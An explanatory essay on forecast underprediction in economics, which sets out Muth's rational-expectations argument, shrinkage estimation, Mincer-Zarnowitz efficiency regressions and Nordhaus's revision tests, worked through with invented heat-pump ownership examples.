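# Does underprediction show that forecasters are irrational, or that they rationally shrink toward the status quo?

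## What does it mean for forecasts to underpredict?

A forecast underpredicts when the outcome is higher than the forecaster expected. Economists have long observed that forecasts of prices, sales and national income change less than the actual figures do. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, examined forecasts of gross national product that business economists, banks, large companies and financial magazines had made for the years 1953 to 1963. In the years when output rose, 43 of the 64 forecasts underestimated the rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) also underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on mathematics problems and similar tests.

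Some people conclude from such records that forecasters are biased toward the status quo. Others reply that anyone with incomplete information should predict less change than will occur, so good forecasting produces this pattern. The argument is hard to follow because "underprediction" refers to at least three different findings, and a set of forecasts can show any one of them without the others.

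### Five invented forecasts

Suppose a forecaster estimates what percentage of households in each of five towns will own a heat pump one year from now. The figures below are invented.

| Town | Status quo | Forecast | Outcome | Predicted change | Actual change | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 23 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 35 | 39 | 46 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
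| D | 50 | 58 | 57 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| E | 25 | 35 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 28 | 34 | 37 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The status quo is the value of the quantity on the day of the forecast. Subtracting it from the forecast gives the predicted change, and subtracting it from the outcome gives the actual change. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error is an underprediction. The error is the same whether one computes it from levels or from changes, because the status quo cancels out.

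When a quantity falls, a forecast can be too high and still understate the change. If ownership in a sixth town fell from 30 to 20 per cent and the forecaster had said 25, the error would be −5, and the forecast would have predicted only half the fall. Mincer and Zarnowitz say that a forecaster underestimates a change, whether a rise or a fall, when the predicted change has the same sign as the actual one but is smaller in size. For quantities that mostly rise, such as national output, a forecast that is too low usually also understates the change, and vice versa.

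### Too low on average

The simplest of the three findings is a positive average error, here 3 percentage points. Statisticians call the average error "bias". In this sense, bias doesn't imply that the forecaster reasoned badly, although readers often assume it does.

A single event can make forecasts too low on average. Suppose that a month after the forecaster finished, the government announced a subsidy for heat pumps that added three points to ownership in every town. The subsidy would be a common shock, which is a single event or trend that pushes the outcomes of many questions in the same direction. Without it, the five errors would have been −2, 4, 0, −4 and 2, which average zero. A critic who treated the four underpredictions out of five as separate pieces of evidence against the forecaster would be counting the same subsidy several times.

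### Two lines through the same points

The second finding concerns a slope, visible in a scatter plot with one point for each town. The horizontal axis shows the predicted change and the vertical axis shows the actual change. Perfect forecasts would all lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Town D lies just below the diagonal and the other four towns lie above it. The average point, at a predicted change of 6 and an actual change of 9, is 3 above the diagonal, which is the average error again.

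We next fit a straight line to the scatter. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest total squared error, and the result depends on which variable we estimate from the other.

One can estimate the actual change from the predicted change. The best line for the five towns is

actual change = 3 + 1 × predicted change.

Its slope of 1 is the outcome-on-forecast slope, so when this forecaster raises a prediction by one point, the expected outcome also rises by one point. The 3 is the shortfall common to all the forecasts.

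One can also estimate the predicted change from the actual change, and then the best line is

predicted change = 1.5 + 0.5 × actual change.

Its slope of 0.5 is the forecast-on-outcome slope, so among towns whose actual changes differed by ten points, the predictions differed by about five. Sorting the table by outcome also makes it look as though the forecaster missed the big moves. The errors were 7 and 5 in the towns that changed most, B and E, and 1 and −1 in the towns that changed least, A and D.

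Regressing the same ten numbers one way therefore gives a slope of 1, and regressing them the other way gives a slope of one half. Both are correct. The two slopes multiply to the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, here 0.5, so they cannot both equal 1 unless the points lie exactly on a line. The phrase "a slope below one" is ambiguous unless the writer states which variable they regressed on which. Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed outcomes on forecasts, reasoning that a forecast is by definition the predictor and is available before the outcome.

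It helps to see what the slopes do when the forecaster becomes more cautious or more daring. Keep the outcomes and the average predicted change of 6, and pull the five predictions closer together or push them further apart:

| Predicted changes, A to E | Forecast-on-outcome slope | Outcome-on-forecast slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (the original) | 0.5 | 1 | 17 |
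| −2, 2, 6, 10, 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |

In the top row, the forecaster had some idea which towns would change more but predicted too little difference between them, so the slope of outcomes on forecasts is above 1. In the bottom row, the predicted differences are too large, and that slope is below 1. These exaggerated predictions are the least accurate of all, even though their slope of forecasts on outcomes is exactly 1, which might seem ideal.

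The average error is 3 in all three rows, so the slope can change while the average error stays the same. Forecasts can even be too low on average and still have a slope below 1, on the exaggerated side. In one of the sets that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied, forecasters predicted that gross national product would rise by an average of 17.5 billion dollars a year, and it rose by 19.8 billion. The outcome-on-forecast slope for those yearly changes was about 0.75. Part of that exaggeration may be an artefact, since the forecasters started from preliminary figures for the current year and, as Mincer and Zarnowitz warn, errors in the starting figure lower this slope. With only eleven years of data, chance could also have a large effect on it.

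### Forecasts that creep

The table provides no evidence on the third finding, slow revision, because detecting it requires several successive forecasts of the same outcome and the forecaster made only one for each town. Suppose the forecast of 35 per cent for town E was the last of four, and the earlier ones were 29, 31 and 33. One such run of upward revisions would mean little, since good news sometimes arrives three times in a row. But if upward revisions were regularly followed by more upward revisions, and downward ones by more downward ones, the forecaster would be using only part of the available information at each revision. Someone who knew only the forecaster's record could then improve on the latest forecast by moving it further in the direction of the last revision.

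Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, built a method on the idea that a rational forecaster's successive revisions to a forecast of one event should fluctuate randomly. Revisions that keep moving in the same direction suggest underreaction, which means changing a forecast by less than the new information warrants. Overreaction means changing it by more, and it usually shows up as a revision that the forecaster later partly reverses.

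A forecaster who revises slowly does not necessarily forecast too low on average. If they are equally late to recognise booms and slumps, their errors will have both signs and may cancel out. A forecaster can also be too low on average without revising slowly, as happened with the subsidy, which nobody could have foreseen.

### Bias or shrinkage

The main dispute is about the forecast-on-outcome slope. People who read a low slope as bias start from the outcome. Town E gained fifteen points, and the fitted line puts the forecast for a town with that gain at nine. If forecasters keep predicting nine when the actual gain is fifteen, it is natural to suspect that they are too reluctant to depart from the status quo.

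On the rival reading, the forecaster combines new evidence with what they already knew. Suppose ownership in similar towns had been rising by about six points a year. Before looking at anything specific to town E, the forecaster would expect ownership there to rise from 25 to 31 per cent. This expectation is the prior. A small local survey of buying plans then points to 39 per cent. Such surveys are noisy, and a figure as high as 39 is more likely than most to be partly due to sampling luck. The forecaster gives the survey and the prior equal weight and predicts 35 per cent. Moving an estimate from a noisy signal toward a prior to reduce the expected error is called shrinkage. Forecasts made this way vary less than outcomes because they leave out what the forecaster could not know.

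In this example the forecaster shrank toward the prior of 31, not the status quo of 25. The two coincide only when the forecaster has no reason to expect movement in either direction. Shrinkage alone also doesn't explain the average error. If the five towns gained nine points on average and the prior was a gain of six, the prior was too low. Whether the forecaster should have expected a larger gain is a separate question from whether the weights were right.

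The disagreement goes back at least to the 1960s. Modigliani and Bossons (1966) named the rival accounts in their title, *Statistical vs. Structural Explanations of Understatement and Regressivity in "Rational" Expectations*.

### What "rational" means here

In this literature, a rational forecaster makes the best use of the information available, but can still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who wants to minimise squared error when predicting rolls of a fair die should say 3.5 every time. That forecast never varies and is never correct, but nobody without advance knowledge of the rolls can expect to do better.

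The economist John Muth gave the idea its standard form in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), which proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Economists now usually state the hypothesis of rational expectations as the claim that a forecast equals the mean of the outcome, given the information available when the forecaster made it. Muth said expressly that he was describing how firms behave, not telling them what they ought to do. He did not claim that their predictions are perfect or that they all agree. Part of his argument was that if theory could predict prices much better than firms do, an insider could profit by speculating or selling forecasts, and the opportunity would disappear as firms caught up. This argument is weaker for people who answer a survey with nothing at stake.

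Efficiency is the part of rationality that we can test with a record of forecasts. A forecast is efficient if nobody could have predicted its error from information the forecaster had at the time. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the available information, and weakly efficient if it at least makes full use of the forecaster's own past forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz used the word more narrowly, for forecasts that are uncorrelated with their own errors, which means that regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of one. The original five forecasts in the heat-pump example meet this narrower standard despite their average error. They might still fail the wider one, for instance if the forecaster had overlooked a published plan for the subsidy.

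Many records track a consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of many people's forecasts. Muth thought that individual departures from rationality would largely cancel out in such an average, provided they were not strongly correlated. But an average can also look less rational than the individual forecasts in it. Muth considered a market in which some firms receive news one period later than others. Each firm makes sensible use of the information it has, but their average expectation behaves exactly like that of a single firm that gives recent news too little weight. A consensus that responds too slowly to news is therefore weak evidence that any particular forecaster does.

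Economists have not settled how well the rational expectations hypothesis fits the evidence. Lovell (1986), in *Tests of the Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, compared it with several rivals across a number of empirical studies and judged the evidence strong enough to compel "the suspension of belief" in rational expectations. He based this judgment on more evidence than the low slope. Muth knew about the slope in 1961, because earlier studies had related firms' reported expectations to the changes that followed and found slopes between zero and one. He counted the result in favour of his hypothesis, because he had a short argument that rational forecasters would produce it too.

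## Would rational forecasts also have a slope below one?

Muth started from two findings about firms' expectations. Averaged over an industry, these expectations were about as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although individual firms disagreed a good deal. The same expectations generally understated the changes that followed. The two findings seem at odds, since well-informed people shouldn't keep underestimating changes.

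Muth cited a 1958 book by the econometrician Henri Theil for the earlier estimates of a forecast-on-outcome slope between zero and one. Muth first used these estimates as evidence against the cobweb theory, a rival account of farm prices. In its simplest form, farmers expect the latest price to continue. After a year of high hog prices, they raise more hogs and the extra supply pushes the price down. They then raise fewer hogs, and the price rises again. Farmers would therefore expect high prices when prices turned out low, and the slope would be negative.

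A positive slope counts against the cobweb theory but doesn't show that the forecasters were rational. Someone who took excellent forecasts and halved every predicted change would also have a slope between zero and one. Muth therefore needed to explain why rational forecasters would have such a slope too. He credited the explanation to John Bossons and Franco Modigliani, who had attributed the slope to a regression effect in an unpublished manuscript. This is the tendency of the best guesses from imperfect evidence to lie closer to a quantity's average than the quantity itself does.

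### Timid answers in business surveys

The two economists had come to the problem through surveys of American shippers, which had a poor reputation. The shippers regularly reported how much freight they expected to send by rail in the coming quarter, and analysts compared their answers with the same quarter a year earlier. The economist Albert Hart had estimated a forecast-on-outcome slope of about 0.44 for these year-on-year changes. He refused to believe that firms made their plans expecting such small changes, and suspected that the forecast changes had been reduced somewhere between the firms' planners and the published total. Other analysts blamed respondents who wrote "no change" without thinking. If everyone else had forecast the full change, about 56 per cent of respondents would have had to answer this way in every survey to produce Hart's slope.

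Bossons and Modigliani (1960), in *The Source of Regressiveness in Surveys of Businessmen's Short-Run Expectations*, checked these explanations against interviews by the business-information company Dun and Bradstreet. The share of firms forecasting no change in sales never exceeded 30 per cent and fell as low as 12. Individual firms' forecasts were also cautious before they were aggregated. Among 39 machinery makers in October 1949, the slope of the expected change on the change over the past year was 0.46. On the fitted line, a firm whose sales had fallen by 20 per cent over the past year expected a considerable recovery, with sales in the coming quarter only about 11 per cent below those of a year earlier.

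Bossons and Modigliani concluded that economists had the wrong idea of what a reasonable expectation looks like. They promised an article to show this, and Bossons (1963) titled a working paper *On the reasonableness of regressive expectations*.

### Muth's ratio

Muth's version of the argument takes a few lines. Split each outcome into the part that the forecaster predicted and the part they missed:

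outcome = forecast + error.

If the forecasts are rational, the errors average zero. They are also uncorrelated with the forecasts, because forecasters know their own forecasts. Suppose outcomes tended to be above the high forecasts and below the low ones. The forecaster could then do better by raising the high forecasts and lowering the low ones, so he or she had not made the best use of the available information.

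The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. When two quantities are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

Var(outcome) = Var(forecast) + Var(error).

Unless the forecaster makes no errors at all, outcomes must vary more than rational forecasts do. To get the slope, recall that least squares divides the covariance of the two variables by the variance of the one we are predicting from. The covariance of forecast and outcome is the covariance of the forecast with itself, which is Var(forecast), plus its covariance with the error, which is zero. Hence

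forecast-on-outcome slope = Var(forecast) / Var(outcome), which is below one,

and

outcome-on-forecast slope = Var(forecast) / Var(forecast) = 1.

Muth stated the first of these equations as a limit that the estimated slope approaches as the number of forecasts grows. With few forecasts, chance can push the estimated slope noticeably above or below that limit.

Suppose someone learns before each roll of a die only whether the result will be low (1, 2 or 3) or high (4, 5 or 6). To minimise squared error, they should forecast the average roll in each case, which is 2 for low and 5 for high. The slope of forecasts on outcomes here is the variance of the forecasts (2.25) divided by the variance of the rolls (about 2.92), or 0.77. The forecast is one too low when the roll is a 6 and one too high when it is a 1, even though nobody with the same information could do better on average.

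For a rational forecaster, the slope is the share of the variation in outcomes that they could foresee. It ranges from near zero for someone who knows almost nothing about how the cases differ to near one for someone who knows almost everything. It also equals the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, because that is the product of the slope of forecasts on outcomes and the slope of outcomes on forecasts, and the second slope is 1 for a rational forecaster. A rational forecaster could therefore have a slope of 0.44, but only if their forecasts accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in outcomes.

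People who expect a slope of one usually have a different picture in mind, in which forecasts scatter randomly around the truth:

forecast = outcome + noise.

If a forecast equals the outcome plus noise that is uncorrelated with the outcome, the slope of forecasts on outcomes is one. The economist Edwin Mills proposed this model under the name "implicit expectations", and Lovell compared it with Muth's. In Mills's model, forecasts vary more than outcomes. A forecaster who understood this could reduce the squared error by pulling every forecast toward the average, so a rational forecaster wouldn't leave the noise in.

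### How far should a forecaster shrink?

Muth's ratio describes forecasts that are already rational. To see how someone might produce them, suppose a forecaster has to predict how far heat-pump ownership will rise over five years in each of a great many towns. The actual changes average 20 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10. The forecaster knows both figures from experience elsewhere, but doesn't know which towns will be above or below the average. The forecaster also has a small survey of buying plans for each town. The survey reading equals the town's actual change plus noise that averages zero, has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the actual change.

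Squaring the standard deviations gives a variance of 100 for the actual changes and 100 for the noise, so the readings have a variance of 200. Half of the variation among the readings reflects real differences between towns, and the other half is sampling luck. The forecaster should therefore believe half of any departure from the average. In general,

forecast = prior mean + k × (signal − prior mean),

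where

k = Var(actual change) / [Var(actual change) + Var(noise)].

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives this formula for the case where the actual values and the noise are both normally distributed. In that case, the forecast is the mean of the distribution that Bayes' theorem gives for the actual value after the forecaster sees the signal.

One can also reach the formula without Bayes' theorem, by looking for the weight with the smallest squared error. For any weight k on the signal,

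error = (1 − k) × (actual change − 20) − k × noise.

The first term is the part of the town's real peculiarity that the forecaster ignored, and the second is the part of the noise that they let in. Raising k reduces one and increases the other. Since the two are unrelated, the mean squared error in the example is

100 × (1 − k)² + 100 × k².

The mean squared error is 100 when k is 0, 50 when k is 0.5, and 100 again when k is 1. A less noisy survey would justify a larger weight. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5, the best k would be 0.8.

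This accuracy has a drawback, which the same chapter calls "a possible danger to individual estimates". In towns where ownership really will rise by 40 points, the survey readings average 40 but the forecasts average 30. In hindsight, the forecaster had evidence of a very large rise in those towns and discounted half of the excess. But before the event, a reading of 40 could come either from a town heading for 40 or from a town with a smaller rise whose sample happened to overstate it. Towns with smaller rises are more common, so the actual changes average 30 across all the towns with a reading of 40.

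Differences in the quality of evidence can also make a forecaster look prejudiced. Suppose large towns have a better survey, with a k of 0.8, and small towns have a poorer one, with a k of 0.5. Among towns that gain 40 points, the forecasts will average 36 for the large ones and 30 for the small ones. A mayor might conclude that the forecaster underrates small towns, although the forecaster treated both surveys correctly. *Regressive Judgment*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that any judgment imperfectly correlated with its target must be regressive. It traces systematic biases to regression that is stronger for some targets than for others.

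### Four forecasters with the same evidence

Four forecasters receive the survey readings and use them differently. Forecaster A follows the formula. B uses the correct weight of 0.5 but shrinks toward zero change (the status quo) instead of the average change of 20. C shrinks toward 20 but too far, with a weight of only 0.25. D uses each reading as the forecast, without shrinking it.

| Forecaster | Rule | Forecast when the survey reads 40 | Forecast-on-outcome slope | Outcome-on-forecast slope | Average error | Mean squared error |
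|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct shrinkage | 20 + 0.5 × (signal − 20) | 30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| B, shrinks to zero change | 0.5 × signal | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 150 |
| C, shrinks too far | 20 + 0.25 × (signal − 20) | 25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 62.5 |
| D, no shrinkage | signal | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |

The slopes follow from the weights. Among towns with the same actual change, the noise averages out, so two groups of towns whose actual changes differ by 10 points have average readings that differ by 10. Their average forecasts then differ by 10 times k, so the forecast-on-outcome slope is k. When two readings differ by 10 points, the outcomes differ by 5 on average and the forecasts differ by 10 times k, so the outcome-on-forecast slope is 0.5 divided by k.

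A and B have the same pair of slopes, although B's mean squared error is three times as large. B distinguishes between towns exactly as well as A does, but then puts every forecast 10 points too low. This affects neither slope, because subtracting the same number from every forecast leaves the variances and covariances unchanged. Only the average error distinguishes the two forecasters. Someone who looks only at slopes therefore cannot tell a forecaster who clings to the status quo from one who makes the best possible use of the evidence.

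D has the forecast-on-outcome slope of 1 that critics of timid forecasts seem to want. Among towns with any given actual change, D's forecasts are right on average. But the forecaster doesn't know the actual change when making the forecast. When D predicts 40, the actual change averages 30, and when D predicts 0, it averages 10. Ignoring the surveys and predicting 20 for every town would give the same mean squared error as D's forecasts, 100.

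D uses the wrong regression line. Stigler (1990), in *Galtonian Perspective on Shrinkage Estimators*, identified the same mistake in the ordinary practice of estimating each unknown by its own measurement. That practice relies on the average measurement for a given true value, but the statistician needs the average true value for a given measurement. Francis Galton, who studied regression, already knew in the 1880s that the lines for these two averages can differ markedly.

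Untrained judgment often resembles D's. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* reported that people's intuitive numerical predictions are not regressive. People make predictions as extreme as their impression of the case, with little regard for how reliable the evidence is. This gives some reason to doubt that careless thinking naturally produces a low forecast-on-outcome slope, because people who neglect the quality of their evidence will tend to have a higher slope than they should. It doesn't prove that professional forecasters make the same mistake.

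C is the hardest of the four to judge from a summary of the forecasts. C's predictions are right on average and vary less than the outcomes, as Muth's argument requires. Anyone who saw only the spreads of the forecasts and outcomes might take C for a rational forecaster with a poorer survey. The outcome-on-forecast slope of 2 shows that C is not rational. When C predicts a rise of 25, five points above the average, the actual rise averages 30.

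D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2021), in *Rationalizing rational expectations*, studied data in which nobody can match individual forecasts to individual outcomes, for example because they come from separate surveys. They proved that such data are compatible with rational expectations exactly when the outcomes are a "mean-preserving spread" of the forecasts, which means that one could reproduce the distribution of outcomes by adding to each forecast a random error that averages zero whatever the forecast was. This requires the averages to match and the outcomes to be at least as variable as the forecasts. In the towns example, A and C pass, B fails because the averages differ, and D fails because the forecasts have twice the variance of the outcomes.

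The condition is stricter than a comparison of variances. D’Haultfoeuille and colleagues gave an example in which 80 per cent of people are rational, 10 per cent are too pessimistic by a fixed amount and 10 per cent are too optimistic by the same amount. If chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the outcomes, their condition detects the mistakes once that amount reaches about 1.76. The beliefs still vary less than the outcomes at that point, so comparing variances alone would not detect the mistakes.

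Americans' expectations of their own earnings were about right on average, but the test still firmly rejected rational expectations. It rejected them for people without a college degree but not for graduates. Passing the test is weak evidence of rationality, though, because it shows only that some rational forecaster could have produced those forecasts. The evidence is even weaker for yes-or-no events, because when forecasts are probabilities and outcomes are 0 or 1, the condition on the spread holds automatically once the average forecast matches the average outcome.

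### A line forced through zero

Analysts sometimes fit a line without a constant, which forces it through the point where predicted and actual change are both zero. This lets them report that forecasters predicted a certain fraction of the change. But the slope then depends on both the average error and the compression of the forecasts, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The slope of a line with no constant is the average product of forecast and outcome divided by the average squared outcome. In the towns example, the average squared outcome is 20² + 10² = 500. For A, the average product is 20 × 20 plus a covariance of 50, or 450, so the slope is 0.9. B's forecasts average only 10, so the average product is 10 × 20 + 50 = 250 and the slope is 0.5. When the line had a constant, both forecasters had a slope of 0.5.

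A and B both compress the differences between towns by half, even though their slopes through zero are 0.9 and 0.5. The gap between those slopes comes entirely from B's low average forecast. C is too cautious about the differences between towns, but its slope through zero is 0.85, close to A's, because the average change of 20 accounts for most of the calculation. A forecaster who predicted 20 for every town would have a slope of 0.8 while giving no information about which towns would change more.

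The problem does not arise in Muth's own model, where every price is a deviation from its equilibrium value. These deviations average zero, so the line passes through the origin anyway. To apply his argument to a quantity that tends to grow, one has to account for the average growth by including a constant or first subtracting each variable's average.

### The average shortfall

The regression effect can explain why forecasts vary less than outcomes, but it can't explain why they are persistently too low on average. Correct shrinkage produces overpredictions as well as underpredictions, and the two cancel out. A's forecasts average 25 among towns that gain 30 points and 15 among towns that gain 10. B's forecasts average only 10 even among towns with the typical gain of 20. Muth's proof assumes that forecast errors average zero, so it can't explain a persistent bias.

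The choice of cases can still make forecasts look too low. Suppose a critic collects only the towns where ownership rose by more than the average of 20 points. Ownership in those towns rose by about 28 points on average, and A's forecasts averaged about 24, so the best available forecaster appears to be four points too low. Judging forecasters by a list of booms they underestimated creates the same problem. An average error is informative only if the analyst chose the cases without regard to how they turned out.

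A real shortfall may also come from a common shock, and D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues adapted their test to allow for one. A common shock is a less plausible explanation if the shortfall recurs period after period, since forecasters can see their past errors and adjust. Defenders of rational shrinkage would then need to argue that zero change was a reasonable prior mean, which depends on how the quantity usually behaves. Mincer and Zarnowitz accepted that efficient forecasts understate changes, but they attributed the understatement in their own records mainly to conservative predictions of growth.

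In a comment printed with Bossons and Modigliani's paper, Hart and Marshall Kolin agreed that forecasters generally underestimate change, and thought that Theil had already sketched a general explanation. But they too were puzzled that firms understated year-on-year changes by so much that their answers implied a reversal of the recent trend. Much of the year had already passed when the firms answered, so ignorance of the future could explain only part of the understatement. Bossons and Modigliani had suggested that the expectations matched the way individual firms' sales really moved. Hart and Kolin were not convinced, and said that the dispute could not be settled without enough data on individual firms.

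They also pointed to an awkward consequence of firms expecting each upswing to reverse. A boom would then be "a series of agreeable surprises", with sales beating expectations quarter after quarter. In a slump, sales would fall short of expectations, and the errors could still average zero over a whole business cycle.

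## How do economists test whether forecasters use their information well?

Economists test whether forecasts are efficient by trying to predict the errors from information the forecaster had at the time. Some tests need only one forecast of each outcome, while others use the forecaster's revisions, so they need successive forecasts of the same outcome.

### Correcting a forecast with its own record

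Mincer and Zarnowitz began with a piece of information that every forecaster certainly has, which is the forecast itself. They fitted the line

outcome = a + b × forecast.

The line shows how adding a constant to all the forecasts or changing their spread could have improved them. When a is 0 and b is 1, the line gives back the original forecasts, so no such change would have improved them.

The usual test checks a and b together, because neither means much alone. In one set of forecasts of gross national product, a was 24 billion dollars and b was 0.957. At the average forecast of 453 billion dollars, the line gives 458 billion, so the average error was only about 5 billion, much smaller than a alone would suggest. If the forecasts fail the joint test, the economist then tests the average error and the slope separately. With few forecasts, chance alone will move both estimates away from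 their ideal values, so the economist also has to judge whether the departure is larger than chance would usually produce.

Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × Var(forecast) + (1 − r²) × Var(outcome),

where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The parts are known as the mean, slope and residual components. For the five towns with heat pumps and the three versions of the forecasts, they are as follows.

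| Predicted changes, A to E | Mean component | Slope component | Residual component | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| −2, 2, 6, 10, 14 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |

Adding three points to every prediction would remove the 9, and adjusting the spread of the predictions would remove the slope component. No straight-line correction can reduce the remaining 8, which reflects what the forecaster didn't know about the differences between towns.

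A forecaster who shrinks correctly, like forecaster A in the towns example, passes this test, but so can a forecaster who ignores useful information. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement*, gives the example of a quantity that depends on its last two values and a forecaster who looks only at the latest one. If the forecaster puts the best possible coefficient on that value, they pass the test despite ignoring a published number that would have helped. Failing the test doesn't prove that a forecaster uses information badly, because the test assumes that they want to minimise squared error. A forecaster who has another aim, or who deliberately restrains an estimate to keep it stable, can fail for good reasons.

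### The forecasts of 1953 to 1963

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test in most detail to three groups of forecasters, labelled E, F and G. One was a large opinion poll and the others were small teams of business analysts and financial experts. The table gives their results for yearly changes. Gross national product (GNP), consumption, and plant and equipment spending are in billions of dollars, and industrial production is in index points.

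| Series and forecaster | Average actual change | Average predicted change | Standard deviation, actual | Standard deviation, predicted | Outcome-on-forecast slope | Slope component, % of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP, E | 19.8 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 0.68 | 9 |
| GNP, F | 19.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 17.0 | 0.75 | 30 |
| GNP, G | 19.8 | 22.8 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 0.77 | 21 |
| Consumption, E | 12.9 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 16 |
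| Consumption, F | 12.9 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 0.53 | 67 |
| Plant and equipment, E | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Industrial production, E | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 1.30 | 6 |
| Industrial production, F | 5.2 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 0.83 | 17 |
| Industrial production, G | 5.2 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.87 | 7 |

The predicted changes varied more than the actual ones in six of the nine sets of forecasts, and eight of the nine slopes were below 1. If these forecasters had merely shrunk toward a sensible prior, the predicted changes would have varied less than the actual ones and the slopes would have been close to 1. Most of the forecasters instead exaggerated the differences between good years and bad years, yet in seven sets they also predicted too small a change on average. The evidence against any single set is often weak, since each covers only ten or eleven years. At the 10 per cent level,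 the joint test rejects efficiency for both sets of consumption forecasts and for group E's forecasts of GNP, but not for the other six.

Predicted changes can be too small because their average is too low or because they vary too little. Since most of these forecasts varied too much, Mincer and Zarnowitz attributed the underestimation mainly to the low averages.

Errors in the preliminary starting figures complicate the comparison. Suppose output this year is 500 billion dollars and the forecast for next year is 520 billion. A preliminary figure of 495 billion makes the predicted change 25 billion instead of 20 billion, and a figure of 505 billion makes it 15 billion. These errors add variation to the predicted changes but not to the actual ones, which lowers the slope. The effect is smaller when forecasters carry the error into next year's figure, because part of it then cancels out of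 the predicted change. Mincer and Zarnowitz could not tell whether the predicted changes would have varied less than the actual ones if the starting figures had been right.

The results also depend on whether the test uses levels or changes. When Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed the level of each quantity on its forecast level, eight of the nine slopes were between 0.91 and 0.97. These slopes are much closer to 1 than the slopes for changes, but they are weak evidence of good forecasting, because a strong upward trend makes almost any sensible forecast of a level correlate closely with the outcome. The slope for changes is lower when the errors tend to be larger in years with a high starting level, which means that the forecasters did not use all the information in the starting level.

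Counts of individual forecasts support the view that forecasters underestimated change mainly because they predicted cautious growth rates for series that usually rise. Across all eight groups whose records Mincer and Zarnowitz had, forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 rises in GNP and 29 of 45 rises in consumption. If they had been timid about change in general, they should have understated falls too. But of 14 forecasts for years when GNP fell, three understated the fall, four overstated it and seven predicted a rise. In private investment, which has a weaker trend, forecasters underestimated ten rises and overestimated nine. Mincer and Zarnowitz left open whether forecasters generally understate other kinds of change.

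Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated a probability of 0.004 that at least 43 of the 64 GNP forecasts would be too low by chance. This calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but the eight groups forecast the same few years and faced the same shocks, so the true probability is likely higher.

A biased forecast can still contain a lot of information. Mincer and Zarnowitz compared forecasts with extrapolations, which are mechanical projections of a series from its own recent values. Group E's forecasts of the level of consumption had nearly three times the mean squared error of the extrapolations. After Mincer and Zarnowitz corrected both for average error and slope, the forecasts had about 38 per cent of the extrapolations' mean squared error. The forecasts contained useful information about consumption that the extrapolations lacked, but they were too low. Forecasters also used less of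 the information in past trends at longer horizons, and Mincer and Zarnowitz suggested that forecasters would gain by relying more on those trends.

These corrections have the benefit of hindsight, because Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated them from the same years that they corrected. Clements avoided this by correcting each forecast using only the forecaster's earlier record. He used data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, for the 50 people who answered most often between 1990 and 2017. Before the correction, some people were persistently more accurate than others. The evidence for such differences was considerably weaker afterwards, which suggests that part of the gap came from how people used their information rather than how much they had.

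### When one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus tested for slow revision by examining successive forecasts of the same event. He argued that this is sometimes a more powerful test than comparing forecasts of different events.

The test rests on a simple piece of reasoning. If you expect to raise a forecast next month, you already have a reason to raise it today. A forecaster who reports the mean of the outcome should therefore satisfy

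forecast today = expected value of next month's forecast, given today's information.

The expected revision is zero. Today's information includes all of the forecaster's earlier revisions, so these should not help to predict the next one. One can check this by fitting

revision now = c + d × previous revision.

For efficient forecasts, c and d are both zero. A positive d is a sign of underreaction.

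To see where a positive d comes from, suppose that news arrives which justifies raising a forecast from 30 to 38, and that nothing else happens afterwards. A forecaster who closes half of the remaining gap each month will say 34, then 36, then 37. The revisions are 4, 2 and 1, all in the same direction. More generally, if a forecaster closes a share λ of the gap each time, then

revision now = (1 − λ) × previous revision + λ × change in the fully updated forecast.

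Nobody can predict the last term from past information, so d equals 1 − λ. A forecaster who immediately takes in all the news has a d of zero.

Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of them. If the forecasts had been efficient, we would expect about half the correlations to be negative. The tests are not independent, since forecasts of related quantities respond to many of the same events, but chance is still a poor explanation for such a lopsided result.

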